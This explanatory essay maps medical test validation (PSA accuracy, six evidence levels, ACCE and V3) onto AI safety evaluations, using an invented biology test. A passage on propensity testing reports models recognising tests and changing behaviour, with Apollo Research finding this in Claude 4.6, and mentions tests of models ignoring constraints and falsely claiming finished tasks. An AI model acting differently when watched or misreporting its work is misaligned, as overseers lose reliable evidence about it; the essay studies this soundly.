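# Staged validation of medical tests as a model for qualifying AI evaluations

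## What does medicine ask of a test, and how does an AI evaluation compare?

Medicine uses staged validation to decide how far to trust a diagnostic test. Researchers establish whether the test measures accurately, whether its result tracks the disease, and whether patients do better when doctors use it. Each question needs its own evidence, because a test can be accurate without helping patients. Drug regulators also qualify some measurements, which means that anyone may rely on the measurement for one stated use.

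AI developers face a similar problem. Before they release a model, they put it through AI evaluations, which are defined procedures that run an AI system on tasks or scenarios and turn its behaviour into a score or verdict. The results inform safety decisions, such as releasing the model, withholding it or adding safeguards. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, points out that these assessments settle whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars. It also calls AI evaluation "an emerging science and immature field". Medicine has had much longer to work out what evidence a test needs before anyone acts on its results.

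### Biomarkers, target conditions and the two-by-two table

Many medical tests report a biomarker. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016), from the US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health, defines a biomarker as a measured characteristic that indicates a normal biological process, a disease process or a response to an exposure or treatment. Blood sugar and the size of a tumour on a scan are both biomarkers. The definition excludes measures of how a person feels, functions or survives. Patients care about those outcomes, and a biomarker is useful only because of its connection to them.

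A medical test consists of a biomarker, the materials for measuring it, a procedure for obtaining the measurement and criteria for interpreting the value. A laboratory that keeps the same machine and chemistry but changes the level it calls abnormal has, in effect, changed the test.

The blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) measures the concentration of a protein that the prostate makes and that passes in small amounts into the blood. A doctor treats a reading above some cut-off as a reason to look for prostate cancer. Cancer is the target condition, meaning the condition the test should detect. To learn how often the test is right, researchers must use another method to find out which men have cancer. That method is the reference standard, which *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) defines as the best available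 method for establishing whether the target condition is present. For PSA it is usually a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines prostate tissue under a microscope.

The best available method may still be wrong, since a biopsy needle can miss a tumour. Sometimes no independent method exists. *A Pathologist-Annotated Dataset for Validating Artificial Intelligence* (Dudgeon, Wen and colleagues, 2020) lists the options for software that reads medical images: a separate "gold standard" technique, what later happens to the patients or, failing both, the judgement of human experts. Its pilot study used expert judgement. In it, 19 pathologists made 1,645 evaluations of regions on breast cancer slides, many of them estimates of how densely immune cells had moved into the tissue, and their answers varied notably. Software's score against such a panel therefore depends partly on how the experts disagree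 with each other.

Once every participant has had both the test and the reference standard, researchers sort the results into a two-by-two table. The table below uses invented counts for 200 men.

| | Cancer on biopsy | No cancer on biopsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA above the cut-off | 32 (true positives) | 16 (false positives) | 48 |
| PSA below the cut-off | 8 (false negatives) | 144 (true negatives) | 152 |
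| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the target condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative:

- Sensitivity = 32 / (32 + 8) = 0.80, or 80%
- Specificity = 144 / (144 + 16) = 0.90, or 90%

Researchers conventionally attribute every disagreement in the table to the test and none to the reference standard, according to teaching slides from the American Association for Clinical Chemistry (AACC). If the biopsy missed a tumour in one of the 16 "false positives", they would count a correct test result as an error.

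Each figure is calculated from a single column, so a man with a high reading cannot learn from either one how likely he is to have cancer. That also depends on how common cancer is among the men who take the test.

Sensitivity and specificity also change with the cut-off. Suppose doctors lower it, so that the test catches 36 of the 40 cancers but also flags 32 of the 160 healthy men. Sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity falls to 80%, with no change to the chemistry. Which pair is better depends on how doctors use the test. According to Cohen and colleagues, a triage test used to rule a disease out needs very high sensitivity, while a test used mainly to rule a disease in needs very high specificity. They add that accuracy "is not a fixed property of a test", since it typically varies with the setting, the patients and any earlier testing.

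### The three questions

**Analytical validity** is how accurately and repeatably a test measures the quantity it reports. If a laboratory divides one blood sample among ten tubes, the ten PSA readings should agree with each other and be close to the true concentration. The handling and storage of the blood also matter, because even a good machine can give a wrong reading on a spoiled sample. (Laboratories also use "sensitivity" to mean the smallest amount an assay can detect, which is not the meaning used in the table.) The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group says that this kind of evidence shows technical performance and "is not validation of the item's usefulness".

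**Clinical validity** is how well the result identifies or predicts the target condition. An accurate PSA reading can still wrongly suggest cancer, because an infection or benign enlargement of the prostate can also raise the level. The usual evidence for clinical validity is sensitivity and specificity, measured against biopsy.

**Clinical utility** is whether using the test leads to better outcomes than not using it. A training presentation from ORISE, a US institute for science education, breaks this into three questions: does testing change what doctors do, does it improve health, and how do the risks compare with the benefits? These questions are hard to answer for PSA. A high reading can lead to a biopsy and then to surgery or radiotherapy, which have side effects, and some of the tumours that testing finds would never have made anyone ill. A man can therefore have an accurate reading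 and a real cancer and be no better off for knowing about either. The two-by-two table cannot show whether testing improves outcomes, partly because it includes no untested men for comparison.

The official definition of clinical utility is somewhat looser. A test can qualify by producing a net improvement in health or by providing "useful information about diagnosis, treatment, management, or prevention". A test could therefore have clinical utility before anyone had shown that it improved any patient's health. A test whose whole purpose is to prevent harm should be judged by whether it improves outcomes, which is also the hardest thing to demonstrate. Researchers have proposed frameworks with more stages of evidence, but these questions are enough to start with.

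### What AI evaluations measure

AI evaluations vary widely in what they measure. Capability tests measure what a model can do. Many are benchmarks, which are standardised sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Bengio and colleagues describe one that rates models by the length of the software tasks they can reliably complete, from those that take a professional seconds to those that take hours. Other capability tests measure dangerous abilities, for example in cyberattack or biology.

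Testers looking for dangerous abilities want to see the most a model can do. This requires elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and further training to bring out the model's full ability. Testers sometimes use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The worst behaviour they find is still only a lower bound on the worst possible. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot rule out a harmful capability.

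Tests of behavioural tendencies, or propensities, record what a model does when it has a choice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on how it tested its new models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, includes tests of how readily the models ignore explicit constraints and how often they falsely claim to have finished a task. Tendencies are hard to test because some models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much of this in Claude 4.6 that it did not consider its own results reliable evidence about the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend).

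In an uplift study, researchers give the same task to one group of people with access to the model and another group without it, then compare how the groups do. The design resembles a clinical trial. It comes closer than a benchmark to measuring the main worry, what somebody could accomplish with the model's help, but it takes much more effort. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier because it considers the trials unlikely to change its view of the risk.

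In practice, developers combine these sources. Anthropic's risk assessments also use outside assessors and expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get the model to give harmful help.

### From a score to a safety decision

Safety frameworks, which are company policies for identifying and managing catastrophic risks from their models, connect evaluation results to action. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares twelve of them with an ideal drawn from established risk management. That ideal centres on an "if-then" rule. If a measured indicator of risk reaches a threshold, the safeguards must reach a matching standard, and a developer that cannot meet it should pause development or deployment.

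Scored against 65 criteria, the published frameworks fell well short, with a top score of 34% and a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores cover written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. But the documents have some legal force, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework.

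OpenAI's rule is fairly typical in form. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development.

Anthropic's decision of 1 September 2026 on Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how such a rule works in practice. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background produce known weapons. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce experts whose skills are the main barrier to new weapons.

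Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether the model passes CB-1. It had "conservatively treated" earlier models as though they did, and this one was generally more capable, so the company applied the matching protections, including automatic real-time filters, controls on who may bypass them and security against theft of the model. It concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch, but still restricted access to some advanced biology. The company released the model to the public as Fable 5.1, with the extra safeguards, and let vetted organisations apply for Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions.

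Doctors also treat patients on suspicion, before the result is certain, when delay is dangerous. They are less used to such a loose cut-off; a PSA report, for example, usually prints the cut-off beside the reading. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a successor model followed on 9 November, again in a public and a restricted form. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that it had not reached CB-2, but complained that nobody outside could tell what higher number would have counted as reaching it.

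### Test E

Real evaluations of biological risk are complicated, and their details can be hazardous, so the running example here is an invented one, Test E. A developer gives a model a fixed set of questions and planning problems from ordinary laboratory biology, at the level of a university practical course. Graders mark each answer for how much it would help a novice do the work, and the marks add up to a score from 0 to 100. If the model scores 60 or above, the developer adds extra safeguards before release: filters on some biology requests, and identity checks for researchers who need fuller access. If it scores below 60, the developer releases it with only the ordinary safeguards.

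The table lists the medical terms beside their AI counterparts. Because the word "clinical" doesn't fit AI evaluations, clinical validity becomes predictive validity and clinical utility becomes decision utility.

| Medical term | For the PSA test | AI term | For Test E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical test | Blood measurement with a cut-off | AI evaluation | Graded tasks with a cut-off of 60 |
| Target condition | Prostate cancer | Target condition | The model really does enable novices to do laboratory work |
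| Reference standard | Biopsy | Reference standard | An uplift study in a supervised laboratory |
| Analytical validity | Repeat readings of one sample agree and are correct | Analytical validity | Repeat runs on one model agree and are correct |
| Clinical validity | High readings go with cancer | Predictive validity | High scores go with real help to novices |
| Clinical utility | Men fare better with the test than without it | Decision utility | The developer decides better, and less harm follows |
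| Treatment decision | Whether to investigate or treat | Safety decision | Whether to add safeguards |

Test E's score differs from the target condition, just as a PSA level differs from cancer. Test E grades written answers, but the developer wants to know whether a beginner with the model would succeed at work they would otherwise fail at. An uplift study could check this with harmless exercises, by giving some beginners the model and others only the usual textbooks and search engines. If enough models went through both Test E and an uplift study, one could fill in a two-by-two table for Test E, with models in place of patients.

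Suppose the developer runs Test E twice on the same model and gets 63, then 57. The first score would trigger extra safeguards and the second would not, so the test lacks analytical validity. Now suppose the score is consistently 75, but novices in the lab cannot turn the model's excellent answers into working experiments. The test is then analytically valid but has poor predictive validity. A test with both kinds of validity can still lack decision utility. If the developer had already decided to add the extra safeguards whatever the score, Test E would not help with that decision.

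The two errors harm different people. After a false negative, the developer releases a model that can help novices but has only ordinary safeguards, and its misuse may harm others. After a false positive, the developer adds filters that hinder students and researchers who meant no harm. As with PSA, lowering the cut-off from 60 to 50 would make false negatives rarer and false positives more common. How far to move it depends on how bad the developer considers each error.

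## What stages of evidence does a diagnostic test pass through?

Analytical validity, clinical validity and clinical utility condense longer schemes that medical researchers have drawn up since the 1970s. The CT scanner, which builds a picture of the inside of the body from many X-ray readings, prompted much of that work. American hospitals adopted it widely in the early 1970s, and doctors argued about how to tell whether it helped patients. A committee that the American College of Radiology set up in 1972 separated an X-ray examination's effects on the diagnosis, on the planned treatment and on how the patient fared. By 2007 researchers had published at least 19 schemes for evaluating tests in steps, many of them developed from the committee's.

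The best-known scheme for staging the evidence on a diagnostic test has six levels. Fryback and Thornbury set it out in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991), and other researchers have since applied it to genome sequencing and software.

### The six levels

Suppose a hospital is considering a new scanner for finding lung tumours.

Level 1 is technical quality, also called analytical validity. Engineers measure how fine a detail the image shows and whether two scans of the same patient match.

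Level 2 is diagnostic accuracy, which researchers report as sensitivity and specificity. They often add the area under the ROC curve, a single number for how well the test separates people with and without the disease across all possible cut-offs (0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect). Because someone has to interpret the scan, these figures usually describe the scanner and the radiologist together.

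At level 3, researchers measure the test's effect on the doctor's thinking. They can count the cases in which doctors found the image helpful, or ask doctors how probable a diagnosis is before and after they see the image. A team at the University of Michigan used the second method in 1972 and 1973 for X-rays of the urinary tract, and expressed each change as a likelihood ratio. If a doctor's estimate rises from 20% to 60%, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5, a ratio of 6. But a doctor can be confident in a mistaken change of mind, or may be right to ignore a result, so the measure describes doctors at least as much as the test.

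Level 4 is the effect on treatment. Studies usually measure how often doctors change their plans after seeing the result, or how often the result makes a procedure unnecessary. It is hard to get an honest record of what a doctor would have done without the test. The Michigan team had hoped to record treatment plans too, but doctors resisted writing one for a patient who had not yet had the X-ray.

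Effects at this level also vary from place to place. *Beyond Accuracy* (Claeys, Prinzi and Timbrook, 2025) describes a trial in emergency departments of a test panel for respiratory viruses. Antibiotic prescribing fell by about 10% overall, but under the same protocol it did not change at some centres and rose at others.

Level 5 studies measure patient outcome, meaning whether people who have the test live longer or in better health than similar people who do not. The strongest evidence comes from randomised trials, which need to be large because most participants gain nothing from the test. If the scan changes treatment for one patient in 20, and the new treatment saves a tenth of those, survival is only half a percentage point higher among patients who are scanned. According to Claeys and colleagues, randomised trials of diagnostic tests often cost more than a million dollars even at a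 single centre, and nearly half never finish enrolling patients.

Level 6 is benefit to society, usually measured as cost per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life, marked down for poor health). If the new scanner costs $2 million more than the old one and adds 50 of these years, each added year costs $40,000.

### Necessary, but not sufficient

Fryback and Thornbury held that success at each lower level is "logically necessary, but not sufficient" for success at the levels above. To see why it is not sufficient, suppose a hospital scans 1,000 people, of whom 50 have a tumour, and the scanner detects 45 of them. Doctors already knew about 25 of the 45 from other tests, so only 20 are new diagnoses. Eight of those 20 patients would get the same treatment anyway. Treatment changes for the other 12, and four of them live longer as a result. The scanner has a sensitivity of 90%, but only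 four of the 1,000 people scanned benefit. That count leaves out anyone harmed by a false alarm.

The claim that each level is necessary is about what must be true of a test, not the order in which studies must be done. A scan that cannot tell tumours from scar tissue won't help patients by informing their doctors. But a trial could show that patients fare better with a test before anyone has measured its accuracy, and the trial may have to come first where no good reference standard exists.

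The claim is weaker at the upper levels, even as a matter of logic. Hayeems, Dimmock and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical utility of genomic sequencing*, treat the first three levels as strictly dependent on each other, but not the later ones. Sequencing might identify an inherited disease that has no treatment. The result then has no effect on treatment (level 4), but it can end years of uncertainty for a family and alert relatives to their own risk.

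### What ACCE and V3 add

Two later schemes divide the evidence differently. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention supported the ACCE project for genetic tests from 2000 to 2004. ACCE stands for analytic validity, clinical validity, clinical utility, and ethical, legal and social implications. The V3 framework covers sensors and the software that interprets them, such as a wristband that tracks how a patient walks. V3 stands for verification, analytical validation and clinical validation.

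| Six levels | ACCE | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Analytic validity | Verification, then analytical validation |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Clinical validity | Clinical validation |
| 3 to 6. Thinking, treatment, outcome, society | Clinical utility | Necessary, but outside the three components |
| Partly under level 6 | Ethical, legal and social implications | Not covered |

The first seven of ACCE's 44 questions cover which disorder is being tested for, in what setting, and whether the test is used alone or as part of a series. Questions about how well the test performs come later. The ACCE Core Group's *Introduction to ACCE* gives the example of classic cystic fibrosis in prenatal screening. "A test for cystic fibrosis" would be too vague to evaluate, because prevalence and the available choices differ between a couple expecting a baby and a sick child.

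Clinical utility is the longest part, with 16 questions. They include whether an effective remedy exists, whether patients can get it, and who will monitor the testing programme once it is running. The ACCE Core Group notes that testing may not be warranted without a remedy. The ethical and legal questions apply to all the other parts.

The main contribution of *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)* (Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues, 2020) is to split level 1 into verification and analytical validation. For a step counter, engineers verify the motion sensor on a bench that shakes with a known acceleration. Researchers then do analytical validation on people, comparing the software's step count with an observer's manual count. A counter with a good sensor but bad software would pass verification and fail analytical validation. Clinical validation follows, for a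 stated population and use.

Goldsack and colleagues also say who should do each job. The manufacturer usually has to verify the sensor, because outsiders often cannot get its raw data. Whoever wrote the software validates it analytically, and the sponsor of a clinical trial typically does the clinical validation. When a measure is too new to have a reference standard, they want stronger evidence of clinical validity and utility to compensate.

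Five years later Bakker, Barge and colleagues (2025), in *V3+ extends the V3 framework to ensure user-centricity and scalability*, added a fourth component, usability. A device may measure well in a laboratory and still fail when people use it. In one study of Parkinson's disease, half the participants had no tremor data because someone had accidentally switched off a permission on the device. A blood glucose monitor was recalled because putting in a battery could change its units of measurement.

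### How fixed is the order?

Specialists differ on whether the six levels should be followed in order, as in drug development, which moves from small safety studies to large trials. The National Academies' *An Evidence Framework for Genetic Testing* (2017), a US expert committee's review, says that Fryback and Thornbury recommended addressing them in sequence. Other specialists in test evaluation read the levels as a ranking of claims that doesn't set the order of studies. Starting at the bottom can save money, since a cheap bench study can rule out a useless test before an expensive trial, but in practice tests often follow a different order.

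Many tests enter use before passing through every stage. Claeys and colleagues note that regulators often approve tests for infectious diseases on accuracy alone, where a drug would need evidence of clinical benefit. Tests also return to earlier stages when a manufacturer revises a scanner or doctors start using it for a different disease, because the old accuracy figures no longer apply. Evidence for the later stages can be published before evidence for the earlier ones. *Digital Health Technologies for Alzheimer’s Disease and Related Dementias*, a survey of digital tools for dementia, found that 69% of the evidence reported clinical validation and 34% analytical validation, while only three papers reported verification. Manufacturers may have verified their sensors without publishing the results, but a doctor choosing between products would have no way to know.

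Evaluators can also skip a level deliberately, by linking evidence from separate studies. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, looks first for trials that compare the health of people who did and did not have a test. If these are missing or poor, it assembles a chain of evidence that the test finds the disease accurately, that a positive result leads to treatment, and that the treatment works. The National Academies describe a similar method for genetic tests, which have seldom had direct evidence good enough to make the chain unnecessary. The Task Force rates its certainty partly by whether the chain has a gap. There may be a gap if the people the test finds differ from the people in the treatment trials. For example, a very sensitive new test may pick up mild cases that nobody has tried treating.

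### Radiology software on the six levels

A survey of commercial software shows how far up the levels real products had climbed. van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, examined 100 AI products that help radiologists interpret images. All had the CE mark that a medical device needs for sale in Europe. (Here the AI is the test, and the patient is what it tests.)

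The review found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of the 100 products. The other 36 had 237 papers between them, about two-thirds of which measured accuracy. Only 18 products had evidence at level 3 or above. That count is fairly generous, because comparing radiologists' performance with and without the software is enough for level 3, and most of the studies used existing data instead of following new patients.

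Those figures describe the market in 2020. A follow-up, *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025), counted 173 products as of March 2023. The share with any peer-reviewed evidence had risen from 36% to 66%, and the share with evidence at levels 3 to 6 from 18% to 31%. Among the 85 products that appeared in both surveys, the share with evidence at those levels was higher, at 43%. But the mix of research had barely changed, with about 24% of the newer papers addressing levels 3 to 6, compared with 22% of the earlier ones. Large trials of AI in breast cancer screening came out after the cut-off, so the evidence is probably stronger now, at least for breast imaging.

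Neither survey could include the evidence that companies had given privately to regulators. And not every product should have to reach level 6. Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that showing accuracy may be enough for software that only makes a measurement a radiologist would otherwise make by hand.

### The six levels for AI evaluations

The levels carry over to AI evaluations with little rewording. The table applies them to Test E, the invented biology evaluation.

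| Level | Question | Evidence for Test E |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Is the score accurate and repeatable? | Repeat runs on one model; separate graders marking the same answers |
| 2. Predictive accuracy | Does the score separate models that really help novices from those that do not? | Test E and an uplift study on the same set of models |
| 3. Effect on judgement | Does the score change what decision-makers believe? | Their estimates of the danger before and after they see it |
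| 4. Effect on the safety decision | Does the score change what the developer does? | A release plan dated before the test, compared with the final one |
| 5. Outcome | Does less harm follow? | Misuse after releases that relied on Test E, compared with similar releases that did not |
| 6. Benefit to society | Are the gains worth the costs? | Harm avoided, set against testing costs, delay and legitimate research that the safeguards block |

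Level 1 is analytical validity, level 2 is predictive validity, and the remaining levels are decision utility. V3's split is useful at level 1, because the software that runs the model and records its answers can fail separately from the grading. ACCE's opening questions also apply. Before anyone gathers evidence, the developer should say which models Test E is for, which users are a concern, and what decision the score will inform.

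Levels 3 and 4 would take little effort to study. Before the results come in, each decision-maker could write down the probability that the model enables novices and the safeguards they would choose. The Michigan doctors resisted this, but a company can make it a condition of taking part in the decision. For instance, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 the biological protections it already applied to earlier models, the new scores may have made little difference. A plan written in advance would have shown whether they did, though not whether the decision was a good one.

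Level 5 is much harder, since serious misuse is rare and a developer can't easily randomise which models get tested. The realistic alternative is a linked chain of evidence. If models that score high on Test E tend to give novices real help, and separate tests show that the filters remove most of that help, then acting on the score should reduce harm. Each link needs its own evidence, because even a perfectly accurate Test E wouldn't reduce harm if novices could get round the filters.

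### A staged proposal for healthcare models

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a staged evaluation for language models that give medical help, and works through several of these levels with real data. It starts from a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues. Given a complete description of a case in a single prompt, the models identified the condition 95% of the time. People who consulted the models in conversation identified it 34% of the time, no better than people who had no model.

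Raman and colleagues attribute the gap to assumptions built into the benchmark. They write it as a sum:

R_D − R_B = Σ Γ_a

R_B is performance on the benchmark, R_D is performance in use, and each Γ_a is the part of the difference that comes from one assumption, a. To estimate the parts, they relax the assumptions in turn:

| Condition | Correct | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write the question, with full information | 95% | |
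| Patients write the question | 83% | 12 |
| Patients and model exchange several messages | 64% | 19 |
| Users reach their own conclusion | 34% | 30 |

The first two falls, 31 points together, come from task assumptions, which are about whether the benchmark's conversations resemble real ones. A better benchmark could fix these. The last 30 points come from outcome assumptions, which are about what people do with the model's answer. A benchmark that scores only the answer can't measure that.

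Their procedure has five steps:

1. After running the benchmark, the evaluator compares its documented assumptions with the intended use.
2. The evaluator collects data on the task assumptions, such as a sample of real patients' questions.
3. The evaluator measures how far performance falls on those data, and developers improve the model until the fall is acceptably small.
4. Experts rank the outcome assumptions by importance and check which ones existing research already supports.
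5. Researchers run behavioural studies or randomised trials on the important ones that remain.

In step 4, as with a linked chain in medicine, the evaluator can skip the trial and measure the quality of a model's advice if other studies show that patients nearly always follow it.

The first three steps strengthen the evidence at level 2, and the last two move towards levels 3 to 5. The 34% figure belongs at level 3 because it measures what users concluded. The trial also measured whether they chose the right course of action, such as going to hospital or looking after themselves at home, which is level 4. The models scored 56% on this alone, and users with a model scored 44%. Neither number measures whether anyone's health improved. Raman and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers liked the model's help and rethought their diagnoses, but became no better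 at directing tests for conditions such as malaria to the patients who needed them.

The even split between the two kinds of assumption comes from a single trial, and each assumption's contribution depends on the order in which one relaxes them. Raman and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration and acknowledge that some assumptions fall between the two categories. Nobody has yet shown that following the five steps leads to better deployment decisions, so the proposal itself lacks evidence at the upper levels.

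They also answer the objection that benchmarks have served machine learning well for decades. They argue that a test environment for coding can closely resemble real use, whereas healthcare depends on how patients behave. Test E is closer to healthcare, because the danger depends on what a novice manages to do with the answers. A developer could follow the same path by first replacing the set questions with ones that novices write, then testing whole conversations, and finally running an uplift study. If performance fell as steeply as in the medical trial, some of the models that scored above 60 would not have needed the extra safeguards.

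## How accurately and repeatably does an AI evaluation measure?

Every later stage of evidence depends on the score. An uplift study cannot show what a score of 60 predicts if the same model's score changes from one day to the next. Medical laboratories deal with this problem first, through analytical validation. For software that reads medical images, Dudgeon and colleagues describe this as measuring the output's accuracy and precision directly against a reference standard. A separate study measures how doctors perform with the software's help.

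### What a laboratory checks

To check a PSA test, a laboratory can buy a reference sample with a certified concentration, say 4.0 nanograms per millilitre, and measure it 20 times. Trueness is how close the average comes to 4.0. If the average is 4.3, the machine reads too high, and more readings won't correct that. Repeatability is how closely the readings agree when one operator takes them on one machine in a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories measure the same sample with their own staff and equipment. Readings usually vary more between laboratories than within one.

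Laboratories also need to know the smallest amount they can detect. After a surgeon removes a cancerous prostate, for instance, a trace of PSA in the blood may mean that the cancer has come back. But a machine often gives a small reading even for a blank, which is a sample with no PSA in it. The laboratory therefore measures many blanks and many samples with a very low level. It then calculates two limits from the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely readings scatter around their average:

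- Limit of blank = mean of blanks + 1.645 × SD of blanks
- Limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.645 × SD of a low-level sample

If the blanks average 0.020 with an SD of 0.010, the limit of blank is 0.020 + 1.645 × 0.010, or about 0.036. If the low-level samples have an SD of 0.012, the limit of detection is 0.036 + 1.645 × 0.012, or about 0.056. The multiplier comes from the normal distribution, in which 5% of values lie more than 1.645 SDs above the mean. About 5% of blanks will therefore read above the limit of blank, and a sample whose true level is at the limit of detection will read below the limit of blank about 5% of the time.

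The reportable range covers the levels at which the laboratory has shown its readings to be reliable. If a sample is above the range, technicians dilute it and measure again. Interference occurs when something else in the sample distorts the reading, as biotin, a vitamin in many hair and nail supplements, does in some blood tests. In proficiency testing, an outside body sends the same samples to many laboratories without revealing the values, then compares their results.

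Each check has a counterpart for Test E:

| Laboratory check | Counterpart for Test E |
|---|---|
| Trueness | Graders' marks compared with an expert panel's marks for the same answers |
| Repeatability | Repeated runs on one model with nothing changed |
| Reproducibility | A rerun by another team with its own prompts, tools and graders |
| Blank | A model known to lack the ability |
| Reportable range | The scores between the test's floor and its ceiling |
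| Interference | Test questions that leaked into the model's training data |
| Sample preparation | Elicitation |
| Proficiency testing | Several teams test one model and mark one shared set of answers |

Trueness is the hardest of these to carry over to AI evaluations, because no model is available with a certified amount of helpfulness to novices. Genetic laboratories face a similar difficulty when they have no "gold standard". Hayeems and colleagues list sensitivity and specificity as the measures to use when one exists. Without one, a laboratory can report only how often its positive and negative results agree with another method's. The developer of Test E could likewise have a panel of experienced laboratory teachers mark some of the answers and compare their marks with the graders'. If the graders' marks averaged five points higher, the developer would know that the graders were more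 generous than the panel, though the panel might be wrong too.

### Blank models, floors and ceilings

A blank for Test E is a model that independent evidence shows is no use to novices, such as an old, small model that helped nobody in an uplift study. It will probably score above zero, because graders give some marks for sensible general advice. Suppose several such models average 12 with an SD of 4, and repeated scores for a slightly better model have an SD of 5. The limit of blank is then 12 + 1.645 × 4 = 18.6, and the limit of detection is 18.6 + 1.645 × 5 = 26.8. Scores of 10 and 17 are both below the limit of blank, so the difference between them is not evidence that one model is more useful than the other. The cut-off of 60 is far above both limits, so a useless model will not trigger the extra safeguards.

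A multiple-choice version would have a higher limit of blank. With 50 four-option questions, guessing alone would average 25% with an SD of about 6 percentage points, and the limit of blank would be 35%.

Refusals make scores harder to interpret, because a model that declines to answer gets the same low mark as one that doesn't know. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to record whether the model's safeguards were on and to read transcripts for subtle refusals.

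At the other end of the range, a test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it no longer separates them. Test E could saturate and still serve its purpose, provided that models near 60 remained well spread out. But the developer couldn't use it for a second threshold that only the strongest models cross.

Harder questions would extend the range, but people are not very good at judging what models will find hard. A report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), analysed the results of 22 models on three benchmarks. One was GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the models found each question.

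### Elicitation as sample preparation

Poor elicitation can spoil a capability test, much as careless handling spoils a blood sample. A confusing prompt or a missing tool lowers the score on every run, so the scores may be consistent with each other but too low.

The size of the effect varies greatly between tests. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone changed accuracy by as much as 76 points. Romanou and colleagues (2026) found that rewordings with the same meaning accounted for up to half of the variation in performance. But in Messing's own experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, prompt wording accounted for only 0.5% of the variation. That figure is a lower bound because the alternative prompts were close paraphrases written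 by a language model. A developer can't assume that any of these figures applies to Test E and would have to measure the effect there.

The computers that run the model also affect its score. Evaluators often set a model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero to try to get the same answer every time. Messing cites work by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which differences in computing set-up still shifted results by up to nine percentage points. On Test E, a nine-point difference could easily decide whether a model is released with ordinary safeguards or with extra protections.

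Companies that host the same model may also run it differently, such as by storing its internal numbers less precisely to save money or by limiting how much text it can take in. The International Network recommends first running a small trial to check that the results roughly match published scores. Medical practice is stricter. Dudgeon and colleagues note that the usual rules for validating software assume it is locked, meaning that its settings and thresholds do not change before release.

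During elicitation, testers try many prompts and keep the one that scores best, which can push the score too high. Suppose Test E's score varies by chance from run to run, with an SD of 2.4 points, and the developer tries ten equally good prompts. The best of the ten scores will be nearly 4 points too high on average, so a model whose true score is 57 will get about 61.

To prevent this, evaluators should tune prompts on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another. The International Network lists failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. In a small test, this split leaves too few questions for the final score. If Test E had 50 questions in total, only 10 to 15 would count towards the score. To keep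 50 for the final score, the developer would have to write about 200.

### Errors by automated graders

People would take weeks to mark thousands of written answers, so evaluators often use another language model as the grader. Messing measured how much such graders disagree on AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models respond safely to requests about subjects such as violent crime and self-harm. Four models each answered 36 requests, which gave 141 usable answers. Three graders judged each answer safe or unsafe eight times under every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperature settings. The 50,760 judgements cost about $12 in total.

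Disagreement between graders over particular answers accounted for 44% of the variation, and the wording of their instructions accounted for about 4%. The graders were unanimous on most answers and split on a few borderline ones, often over whether a refusal was adequate. Stronger graders still disagreed. When Messing used three leading models from early 2026 as graders, this disagreement accounted for 61% of the variation, although a share can also rise because other sources of variation shrink.

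An evaluator who used a single grader and calculated the margin of error in the usual way would have understated it by 43%, reporting 4 points, for example, instead of about 7. Using three graders and three wordings cut the error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The full design cost 120 times as much and cut the error by only another 3%.

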